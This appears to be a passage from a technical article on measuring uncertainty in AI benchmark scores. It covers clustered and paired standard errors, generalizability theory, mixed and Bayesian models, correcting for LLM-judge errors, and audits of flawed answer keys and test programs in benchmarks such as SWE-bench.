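| Wilson | 0% to 28% | 60% to 98% |
| Bayesian | 0.2% to 28% | 59% to 98% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 31% | 55% to 99.7% |

Wang considers the normal approximation good enough above about 100 items, while Bowyer and colleagues advise against it below a few hundred and deliberately give no fixed threshold. This disagreement matters little in practice for a single percentage, because the better methods are just as easy to use and agree with the normal approximation on large tests. For the 60% on 92 pairs, the Wilson interval is 49.8% to 69.4%, almost the same as the normal approximation gives. Repeated proposals are a bigger problem there than the choice of approximation, and the Wilson formula does not correct for them.

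### Items that come in groups

Many benchmarks contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong, so ten questions about one passage tell the evaluator less than ten questions about ten passages. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which allows for this:

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) )

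SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the mean score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different items i and j in the same group. If items in a group tend to succeed or fail together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows.

Suppose a test has 50 passages with two questions each, and the model always gets both right or both wrong, with 60% right overall. The ordinary standard error for 100 questions is 4.9 points. The clustered standard error adds a term for the correlation between questions on the same passage. For each passage, this term counts the product of the two questions' deviations from the mean score twice, once for each ordering of the pair. These products average 0.24, so the 100 of them sum to 24. Dividing by 100² gives 0.0024, which doubles the squared standard error to 0.0048. The clustered standard error is therefore 6.9 points, the same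 as for 50 independent questions.

Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests with several questions per passage, and MGSM contains 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages. The last column shows the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
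|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a much less precise score. When items come in equal groups of m, the variance of the score is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the items were independent, where ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. For MGSM, which has groups of ten, the standard error is 1.88 times as large as it would be with independent items, which implies a ρ of about 0.28.

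The correlation, ρ, differs greatly between benchmarks. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a small maths model on GSM-Symbolic, which produces many variants of a school maths problem from one template by changing details such as the numbers. For this model, ρ was about 0.74. When Qiu repeatedly drew one problem from each of 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories, ρ was only about 0.04. Taking 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random increased the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

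Clustered methods estimate the variation between groups from the groups in the test, so they need a reasonable number of groups. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the target score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, which is closely related to the clustered standard error, raised this to 85%. When all 40 software tasks came from one repository, resampling repositories never worked, because there was no second repository to compare. Qiu instead takes ρ from a pilot or from earlier models' results and multiplies the ordinary standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). For the ten templates this gives 3.4 × 2.77, or 9.4 points, close to the measured 9.2. The correction worked much less well when the score was the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts.

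The humanoid test's ten tasks can likewise be treated as a sample from a larger population of household and table-top tasks. The clustered formula then gives a standard error of at least 10.8 points, because Astra's results differed so much between tasks. Ten groups are too few for that figure to be reliable, but for a claim about new tasks it is clearly more realistic than the 4.9 points from the simple formula.

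The safety proposals are harder to handle because each item contains two of them and so belongs to two overlapping groups, whereas Miller's formula puts every item in exactly one group.

### Comparing two models on the same items

Two models that attempt the same items both benefit if those items happen to be easy. A comparison can use this by taking the difference between the models' scores on each item and then calculating the standard error of the average difference. In terms of variances:

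Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same items. Suppose that on 100 items both models are right on 56 and both wrong on 28, A alone is right on 12, and B alone on 4. A scores 68% and B 60%. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate tests gives the eight-point difference a standard error of 6.8 points, so it could easily be chance. Subtracting B's score from A's on each item gives +1 on 12 items, −1 on 4 and 0 on the other 84. The variance of these differences is 0.16 − 0.08², or about 0.154, which gives their mean a standard error of 3.9 points. Without any extra testing, the paired analysis puts the eight-point difference just over two standard errors from zero.

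Wang applied this to every pair of models on many benchmarks, more than 100,000 pairs in all, using millions of results on individual questions. Where a model had answered the same question several times, Wang could also split the paired variance:

Var(A − B) = Var(x_A − x_B) + E(σ_A²) + E(σ_B²)

The first term is paired item variation, which comes from items that suit one model better than the other. The rest is paired run variation, which was larger in most of the comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the standard error from items was typically less than half the standard error from runs. The same questions are hard for similar models, so much of the item variation cancels when the models are compared. Run variation doesn't cancel because it is independent for each model.

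Zhou and colleagues found that extra runs hardly improve the precision of single scores, where differences in item difficulty remain. Extra runs can help more when two models are compared on the same items, because much of the variation in difficulty cancels. Suppose each model has an item variance of 1 and a run variance of 0.34, about the typical ratio in their data, and the two models' success rates have a correlation of 0.9. For one model's score, runs account for a quarter of the variance. For the paired difference, the item variance is 2 × (1 − 0.9), or 0.2, and the run variance is 0.68, more than three quarters of the total. Unlimited runs would more than halve the standard error of the difference.

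Wang gives typical figures, in percentage points, for models that solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged runs | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one run | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged runs | 1–2 | 2–4 |

The last column shows the smallest observed difference that would be significant at the 5% level. Pairing and averaging each reduce this from 11 points to 8, and together they reduce it to between 2 and 4. If the true difference were that large, a test would detect it only about half the time. For a test to detect it 80% of the time, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.96. Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference that often could take 969 independent questions, even with pairing and no run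 variation.

Wang's finding has exceptions, including tests at low temperature. It comes only from tests with right and wrong answers, and Wang did not correct for clustered items. Averaging many runs also has a drawback, because it can make a tiny difference statistically significant. If one model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and another has a 61% chance, the models do differ, but someone still has to decide whether one percentage point matters.

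### Two common mistakes

Some evaluators run the whole benchmark several times and report the spread of the total scores as the uncertainty. This spread leaves out the variation from the choice of items. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, an AI agent benchmark with fewer than 100 tasks, for basing its confidence intervals on this spread.

*Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred language models, gives the standard deviation over three runs and correctly calls it run-to-run variance. It is below one point for almost 90% of the results and averages 1.3 points on one cultural test with 180 questions. These figures do not include uncertainty from the choice of questions. With that included, any score between 20% and 80% on 180 independent questions has a standard error of at least about 3 points, so treating 1.3 points as the full uncertainty would greatly understate it.

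Three run totals also give a poor estimate of the variation between runs. Calculating the variance between runs for each item and then averaging over the items gives a better one. In Wang's simulation with 100 items and five runs, this method made the variance of the estimate about 500 times smaller.

The opposite mistake is to count every run as a new item. Zhou and colleagues had 99 problems with five runs each, or 495 results. If a model passes 60% of them, the formula for independent results gives a standard error of 2.2 points. But runs on the same problem are strongly correlated, with a typical ρ of 0.74 in their data. The clustering factor for groups of five is then √(1 + 4 × 0.74), or about 2, so the correct standard error for new problems is about 4.4 points, twice the independent-results figure. For the 99 problems themselves, only run variation matters, and the standard error is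 about 1.1 points, or half that figure.

The safe procedure is to average the runs for each item and then calculate the standard error from the item averages, or from the cluster averages if the items are clustered. When Zhou and colleagues compared the models by resampling whole problems, they could not distinguish 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in their ranking at the 95% level.

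## Estimating the sources of variation with repeated and crossed tests

An evaluator has to vary a source to measure how much it contributes to the variation in scores. Repeating runs lets them measure the variation between runs, but models, prompts and judges are also sources of variation. A crossed test combines every level of one source with every level of another, for example by giving all the models the same items and all their answers to the same judges.

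| Test | Sources that the results separate |
|---|---|
| One model, one run per item | None, only the total variance |
| One model, several runs per item | Items and runs |
| Several models, one run per item | Models and items, but not interactions from runs |
| Several models, several runs per item | Models, items, interactions and runs |
| The same, with several judges for every answer | Also judges and their interactions |

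An interaction is an effect of a particular combination, such as an item that suits one model better than another. With one run per combination, it cannot be distinguished from random error. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, has this limitation. Its 14,400 scores cover every combination of 300 writers, two tasks, six text encoders and four scoring methods once each, so the four-way interaction cannot be separated from random error.

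An evaluation with only one judge or one prompt can't be used to estimate how much scores vary across judges or prompts. If the only judge is lenient and raises every score by five points, the results are the same as if every model were five points better.

### A worked example

In this invented test, three models attempt four items twice. A correct answer scores 1.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Mean |
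|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.75 |
| Model B | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| Model C | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Mean | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

First, the run variance is the average of the variances within the 12 cells. Each cell's variance is the sum of squared deviations from its mean, divided by one less than the number of results. This is 0 if the cell's two results are equal and 0.5 if one is 1 and the other is 0. Only two cells contain different results, so the run variance is 2 × 0.5/12, or 0.083.

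To estimate the interaction variance, the evaluator first predicts each cell's average by adding the model's mean to the item's mean and subtracting the overall mean. For model A on item 2, the prediction is 0.75 + 0.50 − 0.50 = 0.75, and the actual average is 1, a difference of 0.25. Eight cells are 0.25 above or below their predictions, and the other four match. The squared differences add up to 0.5, and dividing by (3 − 1) × (4 − 1) gives 0.083. This figure includes half the run variance, 0.042, because each cell averages two runs. Subtracting that half leaves an interaction variance of 0.042.

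The four item means have a variance of 0.167. Each averages over three models and six runs, so interactions and runs contribute 0.042/3 + 0.083/6 = 0.028, which leaves 0.139 for the items. The three model means have a variance of 0.0625. Each averages over four items and eight runs, so interactions and runs contribute 0.042/4 + 0.083/8 = 0.021, which leaves 0.042 for the models.

| Source | Variance component | Share |
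|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.139 | 45% |
| Runs | 0.083 | 27% |
| Models | 0.042 | 14% |
| Model–item interaction | 0.042 | 14% |

The components add up to 0.306, although the variance of right-or-wrong scores can't exceed 0.25. Three models and four items are far too few for reliable estimates.

### Generalizability theory

This method comes from generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on educational and psychological testing. *Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) quotes the book's starting point, that people who use a test score are almost never interested in the particular questions, tester or moment. Many other observations would have served them equally well. The universe score is a person's average over all these acceptable observations, and the theory is used to estimate how accurately the observed score represents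 it.

The object of measurement is what the test is meant to tell apart, usually people in education and models in AI evaluation. A facet is a set of similar conditions, such as items, prompts or judges. A generalizability study, or G study, estimates the variance components. A decision study, or D study, then uses those estimates to predict the error of a new design.

For a test with n items and K runs per item, the D study uses two formulas:

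Absolute error variance = (items + interaction)/n + runs/(nK)

Relative error variance = interaction/n + runs/(nK)

Absolute error is the error in a model's score, while relative error is the error in its position compared with the other models. Relative error leaves out item difficulty because it affects all the models equally. With the components from the example and 100 items run once each, the absolute standard error is 5.1 points and the relative standard error is 3.5 points.

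*Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) applies the theory to a hypothetical writing test with two facets, essay prompts and raters. The D study divides each variance component by the number of prompts, raters or both that it is averaged over.

| Source | One prompt, one rater | Three prompts, two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Prompts | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Raters | 0.02 | 0.01 |
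| Writer–prompt interaction | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Writer–rater interaction | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Prompt–rater interaction | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Three-way interaction and other error | 0.12 | 0.02 |

With three prompts and two raters, all the rows except the first add up to an absolute error variance of 0.12. The relative error variance is 0.09. The generalizability coefficient is the writers' variance divided by the sum of the writers' variance and the relative error variance, which is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09), or 0.74.

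Doubling the number of prompts raises the coefficient to 0.82. An older formula that treats all error as one quantity predicts 0.85, which is too high because adding prompts does not reduce the disagreement between raters. Using a different pair of raters for each prompt would reduce the absolute error variance from 0.12 to 0.10 with no additional grading, because six raters would contribute instead of two. Brennan still prefers a fully crossed design for the G study, because the variance components estimated from it can be used to predict the error of many other designs.

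### Fixed and random facets

A facet is random if its levels stand for others that could have been used instead, and fixed if the conclusion concerns only the levels in the test. The investigator chooses between them, and the choice can greatly change the interval even with the same data.

In Brennan's example, another investigator plans to use the same three prompts every time. A writer's particular strength on those prompts then counts as part of the universe score, so the variance of universe scores rises from 0.25 to 0.30. The absolute error variance falls from 0.12 to 0.05. However, the investigator can no longer draw conclusions about other prompts.

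Treating a benchmark's items as fixed gives an interval for benchmark accuracy, and treating them as random gives one for generalized accuracy. In the example with three models, a model's score has a standard error of 10 points as an estimate of performance on the same four items, and 24 points as an estimate of performance on similar items. An analyst must also choose whether to treat judges as fixed, so that the score describes how one particular judge would grade a model's answers, or as random, so that it describes how competent judges in general would grade them.

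In 1965 the psychologist Jane Loevinger objected that test developers almost always select items by expert judgment, so treating the items as a random sample misrepresents how they were chosen. She also argued that random sampling requires a population that someone could in principle list. Shavelson and Webb suggest a reply based on the statistician Bruno de Finetti's idea of exchangeability. Items can count as random if the developer could swap them for unused ones without changing the expected pattern of results. This makes the assumption of randomness easier to satisfy, but someone still has to defend it. For example, if a developer kept only questions that an earlier model got wrong, those questions are not exchangeable with the discarded ones.

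### Mixed models for right-or-wrong answers

Adding effects on the percentage scale can give impossible results. In the example, the predicted average for model A on item 1 is 0.75 + 1.00 − 0.50, or 125%. A generalized linear mixed model avoids this by adding the effects on a scale without limits:

Y ~ Bernoulli(p)

log(p/(1 − p)) = μ + α + b, with b ~ Normal(0, σ²)

Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the chance of a correct answer. The left side of the second equation is the logit of p, which is zero when p is 50% and can take any value. On the right, μ is the overall level, α is a fixed effect for the model, and b is a random effect for the item. The word "mixed" refers to combining fixed and random effects.

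A model with a 75% chance of answering an item of typical difficulty correctly has a logit of 1.1 on that item. Its logit falls to −0.9 and its chance to 29% on an item two units harder, and they rise to 3.1 and 96% on an item two units easier. If the item effects have a standard deviation of 2, the model's generalized accuracy, which is its average chance over all such items, is about 66%. This is below 75% because hard items lower its chance by more than easy ones raise it.

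*Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), a paper on measuring the environmental impact of AI research, uses a model of this kind to compare language models that answered yes/no questions about 200 papers. The language models and questions have fixed effects, and the papers have random effects. Four of the language models did not differ significantly from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in how often they answered yes, but they could still have given different answers about individual papers and so differed in accuracy.

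Keller and colleagues applied mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). NIST's summary compares the resulting 95% intervals on GPQA-Diamond with those from two simpler methods.

| Method | Intervals for benchmark accuracy | Intervals for generalized accuracy |
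|---|---|---|
| Ordinary formula for independent items | Much too wide | Valid, but the widest |
| Averages that use repeated runs | Valid | Valid and narrower |
| Mixed model | Not compared | Narrowest |

The accuracy estimates were similar, so the gain was in precision. The mixed model's narrower intervals are reliable only if its extra assumptions are approximately right, though the results provide some ways to check them.

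The mixed model also estimates the difficulty of each question, which can help evaluators find faulty ones. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to these estimates. Humans and models may find different questions difficult, or the labels may be poor guides to difficulty even for humans.

Two tasks can have similar average scores but different patterns of variation. In BIG-Bench Hard, models averaged about 83% on both Penguins in a Table, which has word problems about simple tables, and Formal Fallacies, which asks whether arguments are logically valid. Results on Penguins in a Table varied more between questions, and less between runs on the same question, than results on Formal Fallacies.

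Suppose a model scores 83% on each of two 100-item tests. On both, the total variance of the item scores is 0.141, and the standard error with one run per item is 3.8 points. If differences between items account for 0.11 of the variance on the first test, ten runs per item reduce the standard error to 3.4 points. If they account for only 0.05 on the second (an invented split), ten runs reduce it to 2.4 points. Repetition is therefore more useful on a test like Formal Fallacies, where less of the variance comes from differences between items.

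### A hierarchical Bayesian version

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) presents statistical methods and software from the UK AI Security Institute, meant particularly for expensive agent tests, where there may be fewer than 20 results per evaluation. The models are hierarchical. For example, items can be grouped into subject areas, and areas under an overall score. The estimate for a group with few results moves towards the average of the other groups, which is called partial pooling. The models are also Bayesian, so the evaluator has to specify a prior for each unknown, which is a distribution of the values considered plausible before seeing the data.

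In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The hierarchical model estimated its accuracy at 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). The conventional 95% intervals are 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%, so partial pooling makes almost no difference with this much data. Luettgau and colleagues describe the conventional standard errors as much narrower, but comparing standard errors with 95% intervals is not a fair comparison.

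The overall score changes much more. Averaging all the answers gives about 78%, because most of them are to reasoning items, while the hierarchical estimate is midway between the scores for the two areas. The difference comes mainly from the choice to weight the areas equally, which an evaluator could also do by averaging the two percentages.

Two areas provide little information about how much areas vary in general, so the interval for the overall score depends heavily on the prior. The prior in this example gives a 95% chance that the standard deviation between areas is below about 0.2 on the logit scale, yet the two estimates are 1.8 apart on that scale. Luettgau and colleagues point out that priors at least make such assumptions open to criticism.

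Their rule for equivalence is also risky with little data. They treat two models as performing equally if one model's interval lies entirely within the other's. An interval of 30% to 80% contains one of 55% to 65%, so they would treat those two models as equal even though the true difference could be more than 20 points.

Another example of why the form of the statistical model matters comes from 11,650 runs by four language models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents. On most tasks, a language model's runs all succeeded or all failed. If every task had a success rate of 50%, ten runs would all have the same outcome only about once in 500 times. A beta-binomial model, which lets success rates vary more widely than a binomial model does, fitted the results better.

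The mixed model with one difficulty value per item is also limited by its assumption that all items separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption by using a model from item response theory. For a language model of ability θ, the logit of the chance of success on an item is aθ + b, where b is how easy the item is and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. When b is zero, raising θ from 0 to 1 increases the chance of success from 50% to 88% if a is 2, but only to 62% if a is 0.5. More flexible models can be harder to fit. A standard software package failed to produce estimates on four of six large benchmarks with results from 2,211 language models, but the paper's new algorithm succeeded on all six.

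### Judges and prompts in Messing's study

Messing extends the decomposition to prompts and judges. Leaving out the terms for temperature, the predicted variance of a mean score is:

Var(mean) = I/N + P/V + J/M + IP/(NV) + IJ/(NM) + PJ/(VM) + E/(NVM) + R/(NVMK)

The test has N items, V prompt versions, M judges and K runs per combination. I, P and J are the variance components for items, prompts and judges, and pairs of letters such as PJ are the components for their interactions. E is the variance from more complex interactions, and R is the variance between runs. Adding items does not reduce P/V, J/M or PJ/(VM), so an evaluator who uses one prompt and one judge will still have these errors however many items the test has.

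Messing tested this on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Four language models responded to 36 prompts, which gave 141 usable responses, and three judges assessed whether each was safe. These are the largest contributions to the variance of the mean score:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Judges | 43.8% |
| Items | 20.8% |
| Item–judge interaction | 16.7% |
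| Prompt–judge interaction | 12.4% |

The wording of the judging prompt and run variation each contributed less than 0.5% on its own. According to the D study, using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would reduce the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight runs would cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduce the standard error by only another 5%.

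The pattern was different on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test scored with an answer key, so no judges were involved. Differences between items contributed about 80% of the variance, and differences between four prompt versions contributed 2.7%. The D study's plan therefore added items first, and added prompts only once the items ran out. With the same number of model calls, running each item three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as this plan did. With larger numbers of calls, the plan also had about half the error of using every item with only one prompt.

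The third test used 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. Three judges assessed each match with five versions of the prompt. With 100 matches, the usual 95% intervals from a single judge and prompt worked reasonably well, but with 2,000 they contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time. The additional matches narrowed the interval around the average for that one judge and prompt, but Messing wanted to estimate the average over all of them. Averaging over judges and prompts improved the interval and, when the judges used a five-point scale, also raised agreement with the human votes from 67.0% to 72.5%.

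Messing also reanalysed 22,198 runs from Terminal-Bench 2.0, the AI agent benchmark whose published intervals include only variation between runs. The data covered 17 models and six harnesses, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. The published intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking. After Messing added the variation from tasks and from how particular models worked with particular harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

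### Few levels and sources that never vary

A component is hard to estimate when its facet has few levels, no matter how many answers each level has. This table shows how uncertain an estimated standard deviation is if the levels' effects follow a bell curve and the evaluator knows each one exactly.

| Levels | 95% interval, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 |
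| 8 | 0.7 to 2.0 |
| 30 | 0.8 to 1.3 |

Messing estimated the largest variance component for the safety benchmark from only three judges. The judge-related share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one of them, which is good evidence that no single judge caused the result but weak evidence about how much other judges would differ. Messing treats judges as fixed in the statistical model, but the interval is meant to allow for new judges too. The formula for the judge variance divides the sum of squared differences by the number of judges, M, instead of M − 1. This is correct for describing these three judges, but when M is 3 it underestimates the variance among judges in general by a third on average.

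In simulations that Shavelson and Webb review, stable estimates required at least eight levels of each facet. With five language models, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) obtained a generalizability coefficient of 0.25 with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, so the ranking could be anything from useless to very dependable. Small studies can also produce negative variance estimates. If the interaction step in the worked example had given 0.03 instead of 0.083, subtracting 0.042 for the runs would have left −0.012. The usual remedy is to replace a negative value with zero, but this biases the estimates, and the true component may still be larger than zero.

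The choice of levels can matter as much as their number. Messing excluded a fifth MMLU prompt that did not ask for a letter, because many responses to it were cut off before they gave an answer. Including it and counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. Excluding it is reasonable if nobody would use such a prompt, but the 2.7% then applies only to prompts that specify the answer format properly.

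No analysis can estimate the effect of a source that stayed the same throughout the test. Using several judges doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2026) gives the example of position bias, where a judge's preference depends on the order of the answers. If every judge favours the answer it sees first and the order never changes, the judges will agree closely and the judge component will be small. Reversing the order for half of the comparisons would reveal the bias.

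## Errors from graders, answer keys and test settings

Adding items to a test does not remove the distortion caused by grading mistakes, wrong answer keys, faulty test programs, judges' preferences or unsuitable test settings. For example, a grader that rejects one right answer in twenty does so whether the test has 100 items or 10,000. These errors usually stay the same from run to run, so repeating the test does not reveal them.

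### Correcting for wrong grades

Let p be a model's true success rate, a the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The expected score, q, is:

q = p·a + (1 − p)·b

Suppose 80% of a model's answers are correct (p = 0.80), and the grader accepts 95% of correct answers (a = 0.95) and 10% of incorrect ones (b = 0.10). The measured score q is then 0.76 + 0.02, or 0.78. The grader wrongly rejects 4% of all answers and wrongly accepts 2%, so it misjudges 6% of them, but the score is only two percentage points too low because the two kinds of error partly cancel.

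The size and direction of a grader's bias depend on the model's true success rate. Suppose a grader accepts a fraction a = 0.95 of correct answers and b = 0.10 of wrong ones. A model with a true success rate of 30% then scores 35.5%, and one with a rate of 95% scores 90.75%. The two kinds of error cancel when the true rate is b/(1 − a + b), or two thirds. The grader also shrinks every difference between models to a − b, or 85%, of its true size.

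Solving the equation for p gives the correction:

p = (q − b) / (a − b)

In the example, the formula gives (0.78 − 0.10)/0.85, or 0.80. Epidemiologists have used it since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers.

An evaluator rarely knows a and b, and has to estimate them by asking people to check some of the grades. The uncertainty in those estimates passes into the corrected score. If people check m₁ right answers and m₀ wrong ones, and the grader marks n answers in the test, the variance is approximately:

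Var(p) = [q(1 − q)/n + p²·a(1 − a)/m₁ + (1 − p)²·b(1 − b)/m₀] / (a − b)²

The table uses the same example, with people checking 100 right and 100 wrong answers. Standard errors are in percentage points.

| Graded answers | Raw score | Corrected, a and b known | Corrected, a and b estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |

With 10,000 answers, the raw score's 95% interval excludes the true score of 80%. The corrected interval has the right centre but is more than five times as wide, and only more human checks can narrow it much further. Because most of this model's answers are right, uncertainty in a accounts for nearly 90% of the variance from the checks. The next checks should therefore go mostly to right answers.

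People could also grade a sample of answers themselves, without a judge. Grading 200 answers would give a standard error of 2.8 points here, so the judge is worth using, but a weaker one might not be. The formulas in Lee and colleagues imply that a judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be right at least 85% of the time before the corrected score can be more precise than human grading alone. None of the seven judges they tested against human votes from Chatbot Arena was good enough, but a small model was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons.

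The correction can also make a comparison worse if the grader treats two models differently. Suppose model A is right on 80% of items and model B on 78%. The grader accepts 10% of wrong answers from both, but it accepts 95% of B's right answers and only 90% of A's. The raw scores are 74.0% for A and 76.3% for B. If the evaluator estimates both acceptance rates from B's answers and uses them for both models, the corrected scores are 75.3% and 78.0%. The correction widens B's apparent lead from 2.3 to 2.7 points, although A is better by 2 points.

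In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. With either of two judges, a − b was below 0.2 for one model's answers and above 0.38 for the other's, so a comparison that used the same a and b for both models ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. Fiedler recommends estimating the judge's accuracy separately for each model, although this requires much of the human labour that shared values would save.

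### How audits find faulty items

A wrong answer key penalises every model that gives the right answer. If weak models pass an item more often than strong ones, its key may be wrong. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used three statistics of this kind to choose questions from nine benchmarks for experts to inspect. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the flagged questions had clear flaws. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a similar method, applied to results from 114 models on seven benchmarks, with 95% precision among the 200 most suspicious items. Some of the errors came from older datasets whose labels the benchmark developers had copied without checking.

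These methods can't show whether an item that every model fails is very hard or impossible, because strong and weak models score the same on it. Somebody has to read the item to find out.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, had experts review Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. The experts approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. Part of the increase may come from the review itself, because the reviewers used answers from leading models as supporting evidence, which could favour models that make the same mistakes. Even so, the reviewers could approve only about a quarter of the questions as written, so the original exam is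 a poor basis for comparing models a few points apart.

### Test programs that are too strict or too weak

Programming benchmarks usually grade solutions with a test program. The project's own developers often wrote these tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a correct solution that uses a different error message or function name. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which two agents followed the instructions and reported an application's name as "Sample.app". The hidden test required "Sample", because the original programmer had removed the ending, which the instructions didn't mention.

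OpenAI audited the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit did not cover the remaining 362 tasks. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, instead.

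SWE-Bench Pro had similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* used an automated filter to pick out 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents with access to the code then investigated these tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. The agents and a supervising researcher judged 200 of them broken, and the engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

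Dan and colleagues went further and repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). In 223 cases the only task-specific change was to the grading files, for example to stop the test program from running unrelated tests, so 66% is not necessarily the share of tasks that gave wrong results. For tasks with revised instructions, a second engineer who had not seen the original wrote a solution from the new text, and the team kept the revision only if that solution passed.

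Tests can also be too weak to catch wrong solutions. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) added tests to half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found that about one in five previously passing solutions was wrong. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. But stronger tests can also reject correct solutions. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the team found 53 tasks before the main evaluation in which their new tests required details of the original solution, and they had to revise or remove those tests.

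The first four columns of this table come from *TestJack* (2026), which reports an audit of individual passing runs. The last column is an estimate of b that assumes the tests never reject a right answer.

| Benchmark | Runs | Passes | Passes found to be wrong | Share of passes | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 24% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 24% |

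Both test programs accept about the same share of wrong answers. The share of passes that are wrong is almost four times as high on SWE-Bench Pro because agents give more wrong answers there. The OpenAI audits show that the assumption behind the last column is false, so the true b is probably higher.

Audits that look only at failed attempts can correct cases where a valid solution was marked wrong, but they miss faulty solutions that passed. If auditors repair or delete the tasks that models fail and leave the weak tests alone, scores will rise even where they were already too high. *RoboBugBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing robot software, measures both error rates of its test program and publishes them only together.

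### Why faults matter most near the top

Suppose 3% of a benchmark's items have answer keys that reject every right answer. A model with a true success rate of 80% scores 77.6%, and the faulty keys cause about a tenth of its failures. A model with a true rate of 99% scores 96.0%, and the faulty keys cause about three quarters of its failures.

Wrong answers in the key make progress hard to see. When a model's true success rate rises from 98% to 99%, its true error rate halves, but its measured failure rate on this benchmark falls only from 4.9% to 4.0%. A score well above 97% would be suspicious, because a model could get it only by reproducing wrong answers in the key, perhaps from memory.

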